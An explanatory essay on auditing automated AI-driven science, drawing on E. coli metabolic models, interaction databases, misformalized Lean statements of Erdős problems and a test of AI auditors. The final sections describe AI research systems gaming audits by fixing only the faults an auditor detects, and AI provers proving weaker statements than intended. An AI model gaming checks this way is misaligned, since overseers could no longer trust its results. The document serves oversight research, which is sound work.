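Correct records can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the language they are formalized in can't express an important fact. *A genome-scale metabolic flux model of Escherichia coli K–12* (Weaver, Keseler and colleagues, 2014) describes a model of metabolism built directly from the EcoCyc database. EcoCyc lists two genes, *ilvA* and *tdcB*, whose enzymes can carry out the same reaction. The model couldn't represent when a gene is active, so it predicted that bacteria without *ilvA* would still grow. In the laboratory they didn't, because *E. coli* uses *tdcB* only when oxygen is absent.

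To look for such gaps, the auditor can list the conditions under which each result held in some of the sampled papers and check whether the records have fields for them. The auditor can also ask a few biologists outside the project to suggest explanations for the system's result, then check whether the system's language can express each one.

This takes several days of expert time. It will miss any explanation that the outside biologists don't think of either.

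### How the program treats missing data

The auditor should find out how the program handles missing values. It might count them as false, leave them as unknown or fill in a typical value. Where Benson and colleagues had no measurement of how fast an enzyme works, they used an average of 6.65 reactions per second. The measured speeds in their table include 0.023 and 21.9, so the true speed of an unmeasured enzyme could be hundreds of times lower than the average or several times higher.

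The simplest test is to change how the program handles missing values and run it again. For the cholesterol model, an auditor can replace 6.65 with a very low value and then a high one. If the recommended drugs change, the recommendation depends on a number nobody has measured. An auditor can run a logical system once with blanks treated as false and once with blanks treated as unknown.

These reruns usually require only computing time. They show which blanks matter, but finding the missing value takes an experiment or a literature search.

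### The rule that turns results into a verdict

Weaver and colleagues report that their model was 95.2% accurate at predicting which strains of *E. coli* grow after losing a gene. That figure depends on how little growth counts as none. Their broad definition includes strains that grow very slowly, and their narrow one only those with no visible growth after two days. It also depends on which substances the model requires a cell to make. The core list has those a cell needs to survive, and the expanded list has those found in healthy, growing cells. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that always predicts growth, calculated from the published counts:

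| Definition of "no growth" | Required substances | Model's accuracy | Always predicting growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Core | 95.2% | 82.1% |
| Broad | Expanded | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| Narrow | Core | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| Narrow | Expanded | 89.3% | 88.7% |

In the last row, the model is less than one percentage point better than the simple rule. It is still more useful, because it identifies 127 of the 163 strains that don't grow and the simple rule identifies none.

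This check catches conclusions that depend on a convenient cut-off. It takes little work if the developers kept the original measurements, but it can't be done if they kept only the labels "growth" and "no growth". It also can't show whether growth was the right thing to measure.

### Reruns with another database or ontology

The auditor can also keep the experiment the same and change the database version, the ontology or the whole model. Changing the version of the Gene Ontology or the model of yeast metabolism has altered conclusions before.

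If a conclusion survives a change of model or database, that is informative only to the extent that the two versions are independent. Weaver and colleagues compared their model with iJO1366, an earlier model of *E. coli*, and found that the two agreed more closely with each other than with measurements of real bacteria. They had expected this, because the builders of each model had drawn on the other's work. Databases also overlap. When Villaveces and colleagues merged 1.29 million records, about a third repeated an interaction already in the set. An auditor would need to know whether each repeat came from a new experiment or was another record of the same one.

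Testing a new database version may take only an afternoon, but changing the ontology takes much longer because someone has to convert the records and check that the conversion didn't lose anything.

### Tests with known answers

An auditor can remove some established facts from the database and see whether the system rediscovers them. The auditor also has to remove anything else that reveals them, such as copies in other databases. This may be impossible for a language model, because its training data may include the original papers. Good results on well-studied genes also may not carry over to obscure ones.

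In a harder test, an auditor takes genes of known function and removes the correct answer from the list of hypotheses, so the system should choose "none of these". If the system instead confirms a hypothesis for 20 of 50 genes, it makes a false confirmation 40% of the time when the correct answer isn't listed.

That figure can replace a guess. In the earlier example of a yeast gene that might code for an enzyme, guessing a likelihood of 0.1 for the "something else" hypothesis gave an "enzyme" probability of 0.84, and guessing 0.9 gave 0.48. A measured value of 0.4 gives 0.66. The estimate is only good if the 50 genes resemble the ones the system will study.

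An auditor can test the checkers by inserting false records into a copy of the database and counting how many they find. If they find 30 of 40 planted errors and also six real ones, there are probably about eight real errors in all. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones.

One dataset became an accidental test of this kind. In 2008 a team submitted about 700 worm protein interactions to the IntAct database, and later discovered that a data-handling mistake had scrambled a third of them. Villaveces and colleagues score each interaction by the number of papers supporting it, the methods used to detect it and its type. The scrambled interactions had clearly lower scores than the rest. This is encouraging, but the original team had already found the mistake, so it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed it from the scores. The article also gives the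 scrambled share as one-third in the text but 46% in a figure caption.

The scores did less well in a broader test. At the best cut-off, 98% of 500 well-supported human interactions passed, but the published figures imply that about 209 of 397 pairs that a database lists as not interacting also passed. The 500 were also easy cases, because the team had selected interactions reported by at least three methods, and multiple methods raise the score. A true discovery that nobody has repeated yet can also score low.

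### An independent experiment

The strongest check is to measure the claimed effect by a method that doesn't rely on the same records or assumptions. When Weaver and colleagues compared their model's predictions with laboratory results and the literature, they made more than 80 updates to EcoCyc. This kind of comparison can reveal omissions, which checking a sample of existing records can't. For example, EcoCyc listed *argD* as the only gene for one step in making lysine, so the model predicted that bacteria without it would not grow. They did grow, and earlier work had shown that *E. coli* has a second enzyme for that step, though nobody had identified it.

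The 95.2% accuracy is weaker evidence, because the team corrected wrong predictions and then scored the model on the same experiments. A fair test would use strains or conditions that the team had not used to make the corrections.

Experiments can also be wrong. The laboratory results suggested that *E. coli* can live without the gene *folP*, but later work found that the strains thought to lack the gene had a duplicate copy of it. An independent assay can take weeks and may need special equipment, so it makes sense to save it for claims that have passed the quicker and simpler checks.

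### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Logical consistency and full provenance don't show that a formal statement matches its source. Suppose a paper reports that a yeast strain can't grow without lysine, and a curator records that it can. The entry is wrong even if it correctly names the paper, the curator and the date, and nothing in the database contradicts it.

The same thing happens in mathematics, even though a program can check every step of a proof. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a program called the kernel verifies that a proof establishes the statement as written. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel doesn't check whether that statement matches the problem someone meant to formalize.

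Alexeev, in *Formalization of Erdős problems*, describes a clear case from 2025. Problem 480, from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, already had a solution. Its Lean version contained a small mistake:

    intended:  n ≠ 0
    written:   m ≠ 0

Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, found a counterexample that relied on both the mistake and Lean's practice of giving default values to expressions that are normally undefined, such as 2/0, which Lean sets to 0. The counterexample was valid for the Lean statement but had no bearing on Erdős's problem.

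People could recognize the mistake because the problem already had a solution. If the wrong letter had made an open problem easier to prove, the result might have looked like a discovery. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports errors of this kind, in which an AI system produced valid proofs of statements weaker than the intended theorem. Some of these statements assumed facts the theorem was supposed to prove.

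Automatic checks can catch part of the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran theirs on about 10,000 Lean problems, including many copies, and found 398 defects that a program could prove. Some statements were false, and others had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. These checks cannot detect a statement that is true and sensible but different from the one intended.

Sometimes the mismatch comes from the source. In November 2025 Aristotle proved Erdős's Problem 124. In Lean Zulip's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Thomas Bloom, who runs the problem collection, explains that Erdős had published two versions and Aristotle solved the easier one. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* lists both. Each asks whether sums of powers of certain numbers can produce every large enough integer, but the easier version lets the sums include 1, the zeroth power of any number.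 Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswrote it. The Lean statement matched what Erdős had published, so comparing the two would not have revealed a problem.

Having a second person translate the claim into formal code can help. In a discussion of an AI-written proof, *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a reader had already written a separate Lean version of the conjecture, and a little extra code extended the proof to that version. Two people are unlikely to make the same typing mistake, though they could share a misunderstanding.

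The checking program can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### Applying the audit to YIL033C

Adam concluded that the yeast gene YIL033C codes for glutaminase, although biologists already knew that it controls a protein kinase. A random sample of Adam's records would probably not have raised doubts about this, but the language check would have, because a biologist asked to explain the growth results would probably suggest that the gene is a regulator, a role that Adam's model can't express.

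The check on missing data reveals the same gap, and the check on the verdict rule would show that the rule never required unrelated nutrients to have no effect.

The auditor could then run Adam's test on ten other yeast genes known to be regulators. If Adam confirmed an enzyme function for many of them, its result for YIL033C would be weak evidence. The final step would be to test the purified protein for glutaminase activity. Until someone does that, the record should say that the claim has not been tested against its main rival explanation.

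### Who can do this work?

Checking a formal statement requires someone who knows the subject as well as the formal language. When Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 appeared, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, said the first step was for someone who cares about Erdős problems to confirm the statement.

People overseeing AI science can't check everything. The research system Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers in an average run. At 15 minutes a paper, a person would need 375 hours, or more than nine working weeks, to check them.

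Software can reduce how much people have to check. Lean Atlas (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) picks out the definitions and statements that can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem. It reduced the number of items a person had to review by 94–99% in three projects consisting mostly of proofs, but by only 27.3% in a project consisting mostly of definitions. Curated databases are probably more like the definition-heavy project, because most of their records are claims that a program can't derive from other records. A tool could still trace which records a particular conclusion used, and people could check those first.

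### Can AI systems audit each other?

AI auditors could read far more than people can. Luo and colleagues tested one on research projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They looked for four faults: poor choice of benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misuse of performance measures, and reporting only the best results. Each fault had 200 test cases, half of which contained it. The team planted the faults that rarely or never occurred naturally.

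| | Finished paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faults found | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms when the fault was absent | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well as chance when it had only the paper. Logs and code helped most with data leaks, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. This is strong evidence that anyone auditing automated research should ask for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and current models would probably do better.

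The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a certain fault. At the measured rates, the auditor would flag 78 of these and 270 of the 900 projects without it. People would have to review all 348 flagged projects, and only about 22% of them would have the fault.

The test was also easier than a real audit because the auditor's instructions specified which fault to look for, and when the team planted a data leak in the code, they changed the logs to match. A real system might have a fault nobody thought to ask about, or might not log the step that caused a fault.

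AI auditors may share the blind spots of the systems they check. Suppose a research system overlooks 20% of the important conditions in the papers it reads, and an auditor also overlooks 20%. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of the conditions will get past both. If they learned from similar data and overlook the same conditions, the auditor will catch none of the system's omissions, and the full 20% will remain missing.

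Luo and colleagues didn't measure this overlap. Their auditor was a Google model, and an OpenAI model wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2, so the test doesn't show how well a model would audit work by a copy of itself. Researchers could find out by giving the system and the auditor the same papers, with a known set of important conditions, and comparing which conditions each missed. Human experts should choose the conditions, because a language model might leave out the ones that models tend to overlook.

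Until someone measures the overlap, an overseer can reduce the risk by using an auditor from a different developer and giving it the original papers instead of the system's summaries. If the system and the auditor both work from a summary that leaves out the oxygen supply, neither can notice the omission.

Overseers should also check whether the system has access to the auditor's verdicts and can revise its work until it passes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) studied AI systems that translate mathematical statements into Lean. Lean's error messages helped these systems produce valid statements more than any other aid did, but they also left more statements that passed Lean's checks with the wrong meaning. A research system that revises its work in response to an AI auditor could similarly learn to remove only the faults that the auditor detects. The overseer should therefore keep some checks,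 such as a set of withheld answers, hidden from the system.
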